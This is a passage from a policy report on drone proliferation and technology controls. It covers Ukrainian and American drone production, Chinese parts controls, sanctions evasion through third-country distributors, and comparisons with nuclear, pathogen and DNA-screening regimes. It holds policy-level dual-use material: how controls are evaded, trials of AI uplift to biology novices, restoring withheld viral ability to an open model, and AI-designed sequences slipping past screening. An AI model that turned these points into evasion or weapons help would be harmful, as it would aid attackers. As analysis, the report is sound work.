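Progress was slowest in autonomy. The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, defines five levels, from terminal guidance to full autonomy, and had reached the first by late 2025. Swarmer makes software that lets several drones coordinate an attack, and a Ukrainian unit said it had used the software more than 100 times. But Steckler reports that in January 2026 The Fourth Law's chief executive called the state of swarming "overstated".

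The new systems also went out of date. Molloy describes innovation cycles that last weeks. As drone makers spread their radios over more frequencies, Russia and Ukraine both needed more jammers to cover them. Some drones then used fibre-optic cables, which made jamming useless against them. A published design shows what worked when it was written, so a team that downloads one from 2023 may get a drone whose weaknesses the enemy has known about for years.

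Commercial parts therefore made Ukraine's first drones possible but could not keep later ones effective. For prototypes and early use, this supports the claim about small teams. It counts against the claim for sustained capability, which took engineers, factories and constant reports from the front. However, a maker that designs its own radio may still buy the chips inside it. The Kyiv School of Economics cites a survey in which only 38 percent of makers of drones and related systems got more than half of their components from Ukraine or the West.

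### Replicator and the Pentagon's other barriers

Money does not seem to be the main barrier to mass production, since the United States has struggled with it despite a defence budget of roughly $1 trillion for 2026. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator initiative, which was meant to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Steckler reports that it had delivered only hundreds of drones by its deadline in August 2025. The Kyiv School of Economics puts the figure at a few thousand, perhaps because it counted later deliveries or orders, but even that is fewer than Ukraine uses in a day.

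Price caused part of the shortfall. Most of the drones Replicator delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each. Its budget of about $500 million would have bought 5,000 Switchblades and nothing else. The same money would buy 1.25 million drones at $400 each, although these have a much shorter range and smaller payload.

Two officials who had worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy in interviews with Steckler. The programme had no budget line of its own and relied on money from the armed services, which insisted on their usual contracts. A committee of officers, some of whom may have lacked technical expertise, chose the drones. Responsibility for the Switchblade was then split between one office for the aircraft and another for its munition.

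Steckler's example of cultural resistance comes from the US Army's helicopter units. In Iraq in 2006, an aviation brigade tried pairing Apache helicopters with drones, and its commander said that this raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to make such pairs permanent but chose the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone that took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apache could. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. Yet the Army kept the pairing until 2025, partly because officers won promotion by persisting and reporting success. Steckler saw the problem while serving in one of these units, but a single programme isn't enough to establish how common such resistance is.

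Putting drones into use is also difficult. Replicator came with no new doctrine on how units should use what they received. The US Army's new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks, while Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler's sources that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. Terminal guidance could shorten that training, but units would still need to share out radio frequencies, keep drones clear of aircraft, and store and transport thousands of batteries.

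American industry is also poorly placed to make cheap drones. One manufacturer said building them in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because weapons makers there face limits on using Chinese parts. Labour costs more too. A Ukrainian drone and electronics firm told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American worker earns. In the first phase of a Pentagon drone competition, a Ukrainian company with a British partner scored 99.3 out of 100 and beat the runner-up by more than ten points.

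The American case fits Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, in which money can't make up for an organisation that is slow to change. But SpektreWorks, an American company that may have as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to supply a long-range attack drone called LUCAS, and the drone was in combat within a year. SpektreWorks had copied an Iranian design already proven in war, and the Pentagon paid for the work and supplied the people to use the drone. The case is good evidence that a very small firm can quickly develop a weapon for a state, but it is still unclear whether SpektreWorks can produce LUCAS in large numbers.

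Steckler expects that a major war would remove most of the cultural and bureaucratic barriers. Industry would take longer to adapt, because the necessary factories and alternatives to Chinese parts would not exist when the war began.

### Where the parts come from

Cheap drone parts are sold almost everywhere, but China makes most of them. OSW analysed Ukrainian customs records for 2024, and Steckler gives shares for the American and world markets.

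| Product | Chinese share |
|---|---|
| Drones up to 7 kg that Ukraine imports | 98% |
| Drones of 7–25 kg that Ukraine imports | about 32% |
| Drones over 25 kg that Ukraine imports | 9.5% |
| Optical fibre available to Ukrainian drone makers | about 90% |
| Commercial drones in the United States | 90% |
| Drones worldwide | over 80% |

Ukraine's dependence is greatest for small, cheap drones, the kind the claim about small teams mostly concerns, and it is greater than official counts of "Ukrainian" drones suggest. Berthelsen and Hartmann cite an industry report that domestic production covered 96 percent of the drones Ukrainian forces used in 2024. But Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China that year, about a fifth of imports and domestic production combined. Some of these may have gone to civilians, but drones that Ukrainian firms assemble from Chinese parts also count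 as Ukrainian.

China's share of the parts supply is harder to measure. The Kyiv School of Economics reports that China dominates the supply of motors, batteries, camera modules and the electronic controllers that set a motor's speed, but it gives no market shares. The motors need strong magnets, which usually contain rare-earth metals, and Steckler lists rare earths and batteries among the inputs the United States relies on China for. China is also on course to control the market for the simple chips that run flight controllers, radios and sensors, though the United States and its allies still lead in the advanced chips that onboard AI needs.

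A ban can encourage companies elsewhere to start making parts. In 2020 the Pentagon stopped buying drones with Chinese flight electronics and software. War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026) counts 17 American companies that now make these parts. Chinese motors remained in some approved drones until the Pentagon closed a loophole in 2026. Companies often certify their own compliance, and the count doesn't show how many parts they can make or at what price.

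Being able to buy a few parts does not guarantee a reliable supply for mass production. A hobbyist who needs four motors can order them from many shops, and no government is likely to notice. The 3 million FPV drones that Ukraine made in 2025 would have needed about 12 million motors, assuming four each. Only a few countries have industries that can fill such an order, and their governments can restrict the sale.

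Restricting sales to one buyer is difficult, though. China limits exports of some drone parts, but many Chinese goods reach Ukraine through other countries. Polish exports of drones to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. OSW expects the supply to continue because it considers a Chinese ban on sales to everyone unlikely. This indirect trade also makes it harder for suppliers to know who ends up with their products.

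### Why a small attacker needs much less

These obstacles largely don't apply to a lone attacker or small armed group planning a single attack, because they don't need mass production. Russia's jammers stopped hobby parts from working along the front line, but most cities have no comparable electronic warfare equipment. An attacker who strikes once also doesn't have to adapt, since the defenders have had no chance to learn from earlier attacks. The skill needed to assemble a simple drone has also spread. Berthelsen and Hartmann cite a report that thousands of soldiers on both sides have built attack drones from common parts, and Ukrainian volunteers teach members of the public to assemble simple ones.

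An armed group can sustain a modest campaign with drones from ordinary shops. Colombia's defence ministry counted 333 drone attacks in 2025. Even if each attack took several drones, the attackers would have needed far fewer than a single Ukrainian brigade uses in a year, since OSW reports that one brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month. The attackers would not have needed to build a factory.

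Even a simple drone is unreliable in the hands of an amateur. OSW estimates that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets, although trained pilots fly the drones and workshops maintain them. Jamming and armour cause many of these failures. An attacker in an undefended city would face less of both, but would also have no workshop and little practice. All of this concerns drones that people steer. An attacker who wants a drone that chooses its own targets also needs software that works the first time, without the months of trials at the front that Ukrainian firms could rely on.

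A group loses these advantages once it attacks often enough for an army to respond. The Islamic State's drone bombings, for example, fell sharply within months of their peak in 2017. Jamming was not the only cause, since the group was also losing territory, but the group had no industry that could design a new radio.

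## What export and import controls on drones have done

Nearly all Ukrainian drone makers import parts, and a government can stop parts at the border without having to find the workshops that would use them. Since 2022, China has restricted exports of drones and their parts, Western governments have tried to cut Russia off from electronics, and the United States has closed its market to new foreign drones. Comparing prices and supplies before and after each change gives a rough test of what controls can do.

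### What the international lists cover

Most drone entries on national control lists come from two agreements between governments. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, aims to stop the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Neither is a treaty, and members write the agreed lists into their own laws and decide for themselves whether to grant each licence. China belongs to neither, though it has said it will restrict missile exports in line with the MTCR.

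| Rule | Drones it covers | What members do |
|---|---|---|
| MTCR Category I | Range over 300 km and able to carry 500 kg | Normally refuse |
| MTCR Category II | Range over 300 km with a smaller payload | Decide case by case |
| Wassenaar | Able to fly beyond the operator's sight, and either to stay up for an hour or more, or to stay up for 30 to 60 minutes and cope with gusts of 46 km/h | Decide case by case |

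A typical FPV drone flies for less than half an hour and falls below every control threshold in the table. Larger attack drones exceed the thresholds, but most of their parts don't. In *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, written with Conflict Armament Research, the export-control consultant Hayes (2025) points out that very few components of the Iranian-designed Shahed 136 appear to meet the MTCR's thresholds, although the drone itself can reportedly fly 2,000 km. European law adds a further gap because it treats an aircraft as military only if it has been specially designed or modified for military use, which for many drones happens when a soldier attaches the explosive.

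Governments try to close such gaps with catch-all rules, which require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows that the buyer intends a forbidden use or has been warned of this by officials. Makers of mass-produced parts seldom know how buyers will use them. Conflict Armament Research traced a relay from a North Korean missile to a company in the European Union, which said it sold the part for many civilian uses, through several distributors and without serial numbers. It could not control what later buyers sold online.

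### Published software and research

The lists cover goods, software and technical information, but they exempt what is already public. Wassenaar's General Software Note excludes software "in the public domain", defined as software "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as a restriction, so code under an open-source licence is exempt. The same note excludes ordinary shop-bought software that users can install themselves. A similar note on technology excludes public information and basic scientific research.

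The American Export Administration Regulations use almost the same words. Software is "published" once someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. There are exceptions for some encryption code and for files that a machine can use to make guns. A separate exemption covers fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons.

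This exemption is broader than it looks, because published software is not "subject to" the regulations. The American catch-all rule on missiles and drones covers 22 countries and, as Hayes notes, extends to unlisted items, which makes it much wider than its British and European counterparts. But it covers only items subject to the regulations, so it does not apply to code on a public website. ArduPilot's developers needed no licence to make their autopilot available to Ukraine's security service, and it is equally available to Russian drone makers. The exemption does not cover a company's private adaptation of the same code for a foreign army, because that version is not public.

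Existing export controls exempt most of the free software and published papers behind the claim that small teams can build capable autonomous systems. Regulators would struggle to control this material, since a free download has no buyer to name on a licence. Any effect that export controls have on such teams must therefore come from restrictions on parts.

### China's controls on drones and parts

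China makes most of the world's small drones, so its rules matter more than Wassenaar's for the parts that small teams buy. It had controlled exports of some drones since at least 2015, and a July 2023 notice extended the rules. The Associated Press reported that month that the government was concerned that people might convert civilian drones to military use (McDonald, *China curbs drone exports citing invasion of Ukraine*).

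| In force from | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | Licences for large drone engines, infrared cameras, long-range radios and other equipment; temporary limits on some drones over 7 kg |
| 1 September 2024 | End of the temporary limits; controls on precise motion sensors; ban on exporting any drone that the seller knows, or should know, is for military use |
| 5 August 2026 | Case-by-case review of all listed drone items going to the United States |
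| 18 November 2026 | Higher thresholds for whole drones; new controls on large motors, propeller blades and autonomy technology |

A Chinese and an American account describe the second step very differently. Guo Xiaobing (2026), who directs an arms-control centre at a Chinese state think tank, wrote in the business outlet Yicai that it freed ordinary consumer drones from blanket restrictions. CSIS's *Why China's UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine's Negotiating Power* describes new restrictions, starting the same day, on selling flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras to Ukraine and Russia.

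Both accounts may be accurate, because buyers can lose access to parts that no published list mentions. Guo counts certain motors among the items that China added to its list only in 2026, so a small motor did not need a licence as a listed item in 2024. The shortage probably came from how customs officers and nervous exporters applied the rules. This explanation fits a Bloomberg report, relayed in Euromaidan Press' *New Chinese restrictions target drone supply chains, vital for Ukraine defense* (2024), that Chinese makers were already limiting sales of key parts to America and Europe in late 2024 while they waited for Beijing to issue new rules.

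*Building the Arsenal*, a study by the Ukrainian research group Snake Island Institute and an association of arms makers, provides the best evidence of the controls' effects. It draws on customs records and responses from 30 manufacturers. Twelve of the 30 reported delays in deliveries from China, and seven reported trouble with customs and logistics. By February 2024 some parts had tripled in price. Ukrainian firms could still buy through Poland, Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates. The head of one firm, Vyriy Drone, estimated that this added only 1 to 2 percent to the price and considered the delay a bigger problem.

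Ukraine's imports of drone components still rose nearly eightfold, from $17.6 million in 2023 to $135.5 million in 2024, the first full year after the 2023 notice took effect. China's share of these imports by value fell from almost 90 percent at the start of 2024 to about 38 percent in the first half of 2025, and suppliers in the European Union made up most of the difference.

That fall probably overstates how quickly manufacturers replaced Chinese parts. According to the same study, intermediaries in EU countries resell Chinese parts, some of which may be recorded as European. Of the 30 manufacturers, 29 still imported something from China. Half bought communication systems from Ukrainian suppliers, but only two bought Ukrainian flight controllers and only two bought Ukrainian cameras. Ukraine did not make motor magnets on an industrial scale. Its tax law also discouraged domestic production,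 because it exempted imported finished parts from value-added tax but not the imported materials needed to make them in Ukraine.

Russia kept much better access to Chinese parts than Ukraine did. Chinese firms reportedly exported at least $67 million of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone makers in 2023 and 2024. Russian buyers also bought entire factories. One was a Chinese plant making about 100,000 motors a month, whose whole output the founder of the Ukrainian company TAF Drones had been negotiating to buy. RUSI (2025) also describes tighter Chinese controls on Ukraine and a growing flow of parts to Russia. Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine and its allies, who want Western money for factories. But the Washington Post's analysis of Chinese trade data also shows growing exports to Russia of one product, fibre-optic cable. These exports rose nearly tenfold in August 2025,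 according to Litnarovych's *China boosts drone component exports to Russia tenfold, strengthening Moscow's war machine*.

This unevenness gives China leverage. Because it dominates supply, it can slow deliveries to one customer and leave another alone without announcing a ban. But it has reason not to go much further, because a complete cut-off would push customers to build their own industries. In the Ukrainian survey, 23 of the 30 manufacturers already planned to stop using Chinese components, though many would do so only if they could find competitive alternatives.

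### The October 2026 revision

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) set out its latest rules on 19 October in *公告2026年第49号* ("Announcement No. 49 of 2026"), issued jointly with the customs administration and the military's equipment department. The limit for whole drones follows Wassenaar's, but raises the flight-time threshold from one hour to three. A drone that can fly beyond its operator's sight for three hours or more needs a full licence. One that lasts between 30 minutes and three hours, and can handle gusts of 46.3 km/h, needs only an export certificate, which the seller obtains by registering the details of each shipment. Guo adds that the limit for drones that spray liquids rose from 20 litres to 80, which suits makers of farm drones.

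In explaining the revision, a ministry spokesperson said that some formerly advanced drones were now ordinary consumer goods and that the change followed information from the industry.

The new controls on motors and propellers do not cover those used in the smallest drones. A listed motor must run on at least 48 volts, deliver at least 3 kilowatts and turn at no more than 3,000 revolutions a minute. FPV drone motors typically run on about half that voltage and spin several times faster. Listed propeller blades must be made of carbon fibre and, if their pitch is fixed, be at least 65 cm long. Parts like these are used in large farm and cargo drones, which Ukraine also uses as bombers. The controls also cover any autopilot specially designed for unmanned aircraft, with no performance threshold, so on its face this entry includes the cheap flight controllers in hobby drones.

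The revision also covers autonomy directly. Exporters now need a licence for technology used to develop or produce the controlled drones, including technology for swarm control, navigation by matching the terrain below, and detecting and avoiding obstacles. Another entry covers a method of controlling ground robots over weak radio links, but only if the robots complete at least 95 percent of their tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. That threshold is hard to apply because, by the same formula used for flight tests, a developer would need 59 successes in a row to show a 95 percent success rate with 95 percent confidence. A developer that had tested less might not know whether it needed a licence.

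The ministry's notice contains no exemption for published code, though other Chinese rules may. Under a strict reading, the notice could discourage Chinese companies and laboratories from publishing new work, but it would not remove PX4 or ArduPilot from circulation, because copies are on computers all over the world. The rules have been in force for less than three weeks, so there is no evidence yet of their effect.

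### Western electronics in Russian weapons

Sanctions on Russia provide a harder test, because 39 governments coordinated them and Russia had strong reasons to evade them. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research examine the wreckage of weapons used in Ukraine, photograph each component, record its markings and ask the manufacturer who bought it. By April 2025 they had documented more than 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons and sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests to trace them.

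Foreign components have reached Russian weapons despite export controls. One-third of the components in Russian missiles and drones carried American brand names. Investigators identified the makers of more than 1,400 components in 20 Shahed-type drones recovered between 2022 and 2024, and all but 15 of those components came from companies outside Russia and Iran. A brand name does not prove where a chip was made, and some of the chips were counterfeit. Ukrainian investigators also found Nvidia computers after the Zaporizhzhia strike.

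The investigators found no evidence that manufacturers had sold directly to the weapons makers. Parts were usually diverted later in the supply chain, and investigators traced many of them to a few large distributors. KB Navis, which makes satellite-navigation units for Russian missiles, stopped buying from Europe immediately after the invasion and bought much more from a company in China.

Date marks on components give a rough measure of how long they took to reach the battlefield. A Shahed that Ukraine recovered on 22 April 2023 contained a Chinese-branded voltage converter made that January, about three months earlier. Another component, found in a Shahed in Ukraine in 2023, came from a batch shipped to Hong Kong in 2017, and parts of the same model had turned up in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. Recently made parts show that a supply line was working after the sanctions began,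 but older ones may come from stock that a buyer built up beforehand.

Missile makers seem to have adapted differently from drone makers. About 36 percent of the components sampled from Russian missiles were made in Russia, compared with about 7 percent of those from Russian drones. In one Kh-69 cruise missile, 29 percent of the parts dated 2021 were Russian, but 90 percent of those dated 2023 were. The missile's makers may have turned to domestic chips because of sanctions, or they may simply have used up foreign chips bought before the war. Makers of mass-produced drones had less reason to switch, because the ordinary commercial parts they needed were still on sale in Asia.

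Wreckage can't show how much the parts cost or how many weapons Russia failed to build because it lacked them. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an answer, but for the whole economy. It compares Russian imports of sanctioned goods with imports of other goods before and after the invasion. The two had moved in parallel until then, which makes it more plausible that sanctions caused them to diverge.

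| Outcome up to the end of 2023 | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Imports of sanctioned goods from the sanctioning countries | down 55% |
| Imports of the same goods from friendly countries | up nearly 150% |
| Total imports of sanctioned goods | down 27% |
| Revenue of Russian firms that had relied on those imports | down 14% |

Evasion therefore made up for about half the loss. Russian customs records, which list both the country that shipped a product and the country that made it, show that most of the extra trade with friendly countries was rerouted Western goods. Firms in science and technology lost about 20 percent of their revenue. Companies that had supplied the military also lost output.

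This is the strongest causal evidence on any of these controls, but it covers thousands of products, not drone parts in particular. Shahed production grew throughout. Hayes and his co-authors cite an estimate that Russia made at least 4,700 of these drones at one site between January and August 2024. A state short of chips can send the ones it has to its most urgent projects, which leaves civilian industry with more of the shortage.

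In 2024 the sanctioning governments tried to make evasion harder by updating a shared list of 50 customs categories that exporters should check with particular care. The list covered more than 90 percent of the components in three sampled weapon types. Because it is guidance on due diligence rather than a control list, ignoring it is not in itself an offence. Hayes thinks it is too early to judge the result, and that the list's greatest limitation is that producers outside the participating countries make many of the simpler parts.

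### Foreign drones in the American market

The United States has mainly restricted imports. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise a drone's radio equipment before a company can sell the drone there. On 22 December 2025 the FCC put all foreign-made drones and their critical components on its Covered List, a register of equipment that national security officials consider an unacceptable risk. New foreign models can no longer get authorisation. Shops could go on importing and selling models that already had it.

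On 15 June 2026 the FCC exempted toy drones. CAICT's *United States*, a notice from a Chinese state research academy, sets out the conditions. A toy must weigh no more than 150 grams, fly for no more than 10 minutes, stay within 100 metres of its user, and go no faster than 10 metres a second. It also cannot have satellite positioning or an equivalent, so it cannot fly to set waypoints or follow a subject. These limits keep exempt toys at step 1 of the autonomy scale, remote control.

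On 3 August the FCC proposed withdrawing permission from older foreign drone models with "military-grade" features. Tom's Hardware's *FCC moves to ban LiDAR-equipped foreign drones from US* reports that the features include lidar, which many camera drones use to avoid obstacles, and could include thermal cameras and swarming equipment. Imports and sales would stop roughly 180 days after publication. DJI, the Chinese market leader, called the label a category error. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but obstacle avoidance does make a drone safer in ordinary use as well as better at flying itself.

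Officials often present several aims of these rules together as national security. The rules are meant to prevent spying or remote interference through foreign equipment, to secure a domestic industry that China can't cut off, and to keep drones away from people who would misuse them. A rule designed to prevent misuse would also stop the sale of an identical drone made in America, but the Covered List does not. A criminal can still buy an American model with lidar, or a foreign one that the FCC authorised before December 2025, so the list does little against misuse even if it works well to reduce dependence on China.

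Tariffs serve the supply aim more openly. On 13 August the White House imposed a duty of 100 percent on imported drones of 25 kg or more and 25 percent on smaller ones and components, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026). The rate is 15 percent for makers in the EU, Japan, South Korea and some other places, and 10 percent for British makers. Duties on parts also raise costs for American drone makers, who were already losing easy access to Chinese parts. On 5 August China had announced its case-by-case review of listed drone items bound for the United States. It cited national security and non-proliferation, but the announcement came two days after the FCC published its proposal.

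### The loosening of drone exports

The United States made it easier to sell American drones abroad while it closed its own market. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, let companies send civilian drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members without a licence. BIS's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drones Exports* justified this by the "broad foreign availability" of such drones. In August, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's summary, *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026), the bureau raised the threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes of flight to three hours and dropped the test of whether a drone can fly in strong gusts. It kept its controls on sales to military users and for military purposes.

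About two months later, China adopted the same three-hour threshold for full licences, and Guo cited the American change as one reason. Each government could argue that a licence achieves little when buyers can get an equivalent drone elsewhere. The argument is sound for any one country, but it also means that when one large producer relaxes its rules, all the others have a reason to follow.

The American rule, which made drones that can fly for three hours easier to export, appeared on the same day as the new tariffs and ten days after the administration proposed banning foreign camera drones with lidar. An administration worried mainly about misuse would be unlikely to ease exports of such drones. The combination makes sense as industrial policy, since it gives American makers more customers abroad and fewer competitors at home.

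### What the controls caused, and for whom

The effect of any one of these rules is hard to separate from other changes in the drone trade. The Snake Island study, for example, reports that the price of high-end thermal camera modules rose from $400–500 to more than $1,500 on the American market, and attributes the increase partly to Chinese export rules. But in April 2025 the United States also raised duties on Chinese drones to about 170 percent. A duty of that size on a $450 module, if sellers passed it on in full, would by itself raise the price to about $1,215.

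A French buyer provides cleaner evidence, because American duties don't apply in France. The buyer told Mezha (2025), a Ukrainian technology site, that Chinese suppliers were asking double the price for thermal cameras "because they are taking on more risk". This is one person's account of one product, but it is plausible that a control raises prices even when sellers can evade it, because they charge for the risk.

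Ukraine's price rises have other possible causes too. Its demand for parts was growing several-fold, and Russian buyers were competing for parts from the same factories. Nobody has compared Ukrainian drone makers with similar firms that faced no Chinese restrictions, as Egorov and colleagues did for goods under sanctions. The American restrictions are less than a year old, and duties changed during the same months, so the restrictions' effect on prices would be just as hard to isolate.

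The cost of controls also depends on how many drones someone buys. Suppose, for illustration, that a flight controller accounts for $40 of a $400 drone and its price triples, adding $80. An army buying 3 million drones must spend another $240 million or buy half a million fewer. A person building one drone pays $80 more and perhaps waits a few weeks. Controls on common parts will therefore cost bulk buyers the most. These buyers are mainly armies and drone companies, and nearly all the evidence on the controls' effects comes from their customs records and complaints.

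Little of the evidence on drone controls concerns armed groups or lone attackers. Drone attacks in Colombia rose steeply in 2025, while China's export controls were in force all year. There is little reason to think the controls prevented further attacks, because they don't cover ordinary commercial drones with short flight times.

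## What encryption, printed guns, pathogens and nuclear weapons teach

Besides drones, governments have tried to control several technologies that spread through documents, software or common parts. Some controls worked much better than others, and the answers to four questions explain much of the difference.

How easily a technology can be controlled depends partly on whether it needs a scarce physical input, because officials can guard a material more easily than an idea. It also depends on whether a published recipe is enough or the reader also needs skill and equipment. The number of lawful users matters too, because a rule aimed at a few people would burden them all. The harm one unit can do determines how many failures are tolerable. A rule that stops nine attackers in ten does a lot of good if the tenth can injure a few people, but far too little if the tenth can start a pandemic.

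The answers in the table are rough judgements. The last row covers small drones, the autonomous systems with the most evidence.

| Technology | Scarce physical input? | Does a published recipe suffice? | Lawful users | Harm one unit can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, plutonium or highly enriched uranium | No | A few states | Destroys a city |
| Pathogens | Partly, since most laboratories order their DNA | Not for most novices; disputed for people with some training | Hundreds of thousands of laboratory workers | From none to a pandemic |
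| Encryption | No | Yes | Almost everyone online | Little directly, but it can hide crimes |
| Intrusion software | No | Often, until the target fixes the flaw | Security researchers, software firms, police and spies | From one computer to many |
| Printed and kit guns | No | Yes, with a kit or a printer | Millions of American gun owners | Kills a few people |
| Small drones | No, though China makes most of the parts | Yes for flying a set route; not shown for choosing targets | Millions of hobbyists and companies | Usually kills nobody or a few people |

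### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, and producing them takes reactors, reprocessing plants or enrichment plants, which are expensive and hard to hide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, therefore tracks both materials. It treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, as roughly the amount from which somebody could make a bomb. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons accepts these inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

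Information has been much harder to guard. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began an experiment in which three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience tried to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. After about three person-years of work, they produced a design that the laboratory's specialists apparently judged credible.

The experiment ended with a design on paper. Building the device also takes machining, chemistry and testing, which depend more on tacit knowledge. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and first tested one in October 1952, more than five years later, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. The Americans had taken about three years. Britain spent much of its time producing plutonium, so the delay is weak evidence of how much missing know-how slows a program. Skill is a second obstacle, but governments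 rely mainly on controlling fissile material.

Inspection works for nuclear material partly because inspectors can tell what it is for. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, uses two terms from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell civilian from military use, and integration is how deeply both sectors have adopted the technology. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons uranium usually contains about 90 percent, so inspectors can tell them apart by measurement. Drones are highly integrated. An inspector who examined how an army uses them would also learn about its weaknesses, which makes the army less likely to let the inspector in.

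### Pathogens and laboratory skill

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the standard example of a group that had money and followers with scientific training but failed to make a biological weapon. In the early 1990s it tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a Tokyo rooftop, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, because the sect had used a harmless strain meant for animal vaccines. It did make a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

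Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, examined Aum alongside state programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that the skill needed to make biological weapons belongs to teams more than to individuals. It depends on specialists who work together for years, and it decays when they leave. Even the Soviet Union needed years to reproduce an existing anthrax weapon at a new plant in Kazakhstan, although it could send both documents and experienced staff. Secrecy makes this teamwork harder, because a covert programme has to keep its people from talking to one another.

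In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and as evidence they cite the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in engineering living things. But most of those students have teachers, a laboratory and a legitimate purpose, and an attacker working in secret would lack at least the legitimate purpose.

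The two sides are partly discussing different weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley studied programmes to produce large quantities of an agent that could be stored and delivered. A contagious disease would spread by itself, so an attacker would have less need for a large organisation.

### Trials of whether AI narrows the skill gap

The 2025 trial with 153 novices, described earlier, tested this directly. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 without it completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it, and at the much lower actual rates the trial could miss even a fairly large effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives a pooled estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

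The results for growing human cells give some support to Jia and colleagues. Experts had expected the task to be hard without a teacher, yet 55 percent of the group without AI and 69 percent of the group with it succeeded. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe.

A closer look at another task weakened the case that manual skill is a barrier. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, and 12 of them (21 percent) completed the task. That made laboratory work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues then checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Among those 29, the success rate was 41 percent. Many of the others had failed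 at a step that a computer could have done. Because newer models give better advice, the trial probably understates what AI could do for a novice now.

AI already helps novices considerably with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices, 47 of them with a scientific or technical background, on written and programming tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, concludes that AI has so far raised ability mainly in digital work, and that carrying out the physical work is still a substantial barrier. Neither this trial nor the hands-on one tested whether novices could obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the organisers of the hands-on trial provided both.

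### Screening DNA orders

Regulators have limited control over the digital part of this work. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading AI tools for biology in which 61.5 percent of the potentially dangerous ones were fully open source. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the published model further on data from 110 of those viruses.

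A design becomes physical when somebody turns it into DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. These companies can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private companies and organisations took the first steps towards screening after scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002. Screening in the United States then developed mainly as a voluntary practice.

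On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more units of the genetic code with software that a government standards agency has verified. They must check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

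It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, the buyers a small attacker would most resemble. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market. DNA makers have unusual reasons to want this, because those that screen must compete with others that save the expense. Their leaders and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, announced in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules without a treaty, to keep selling in the United States.

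Screening software looks for sequences similar to known dangerous ones, but Chan and colleagues warn that AI can design sequences that do the same harm and look quite different. Screening will therefore need constant updating, as the jammers and radios in Ukraine do.

### Encryption

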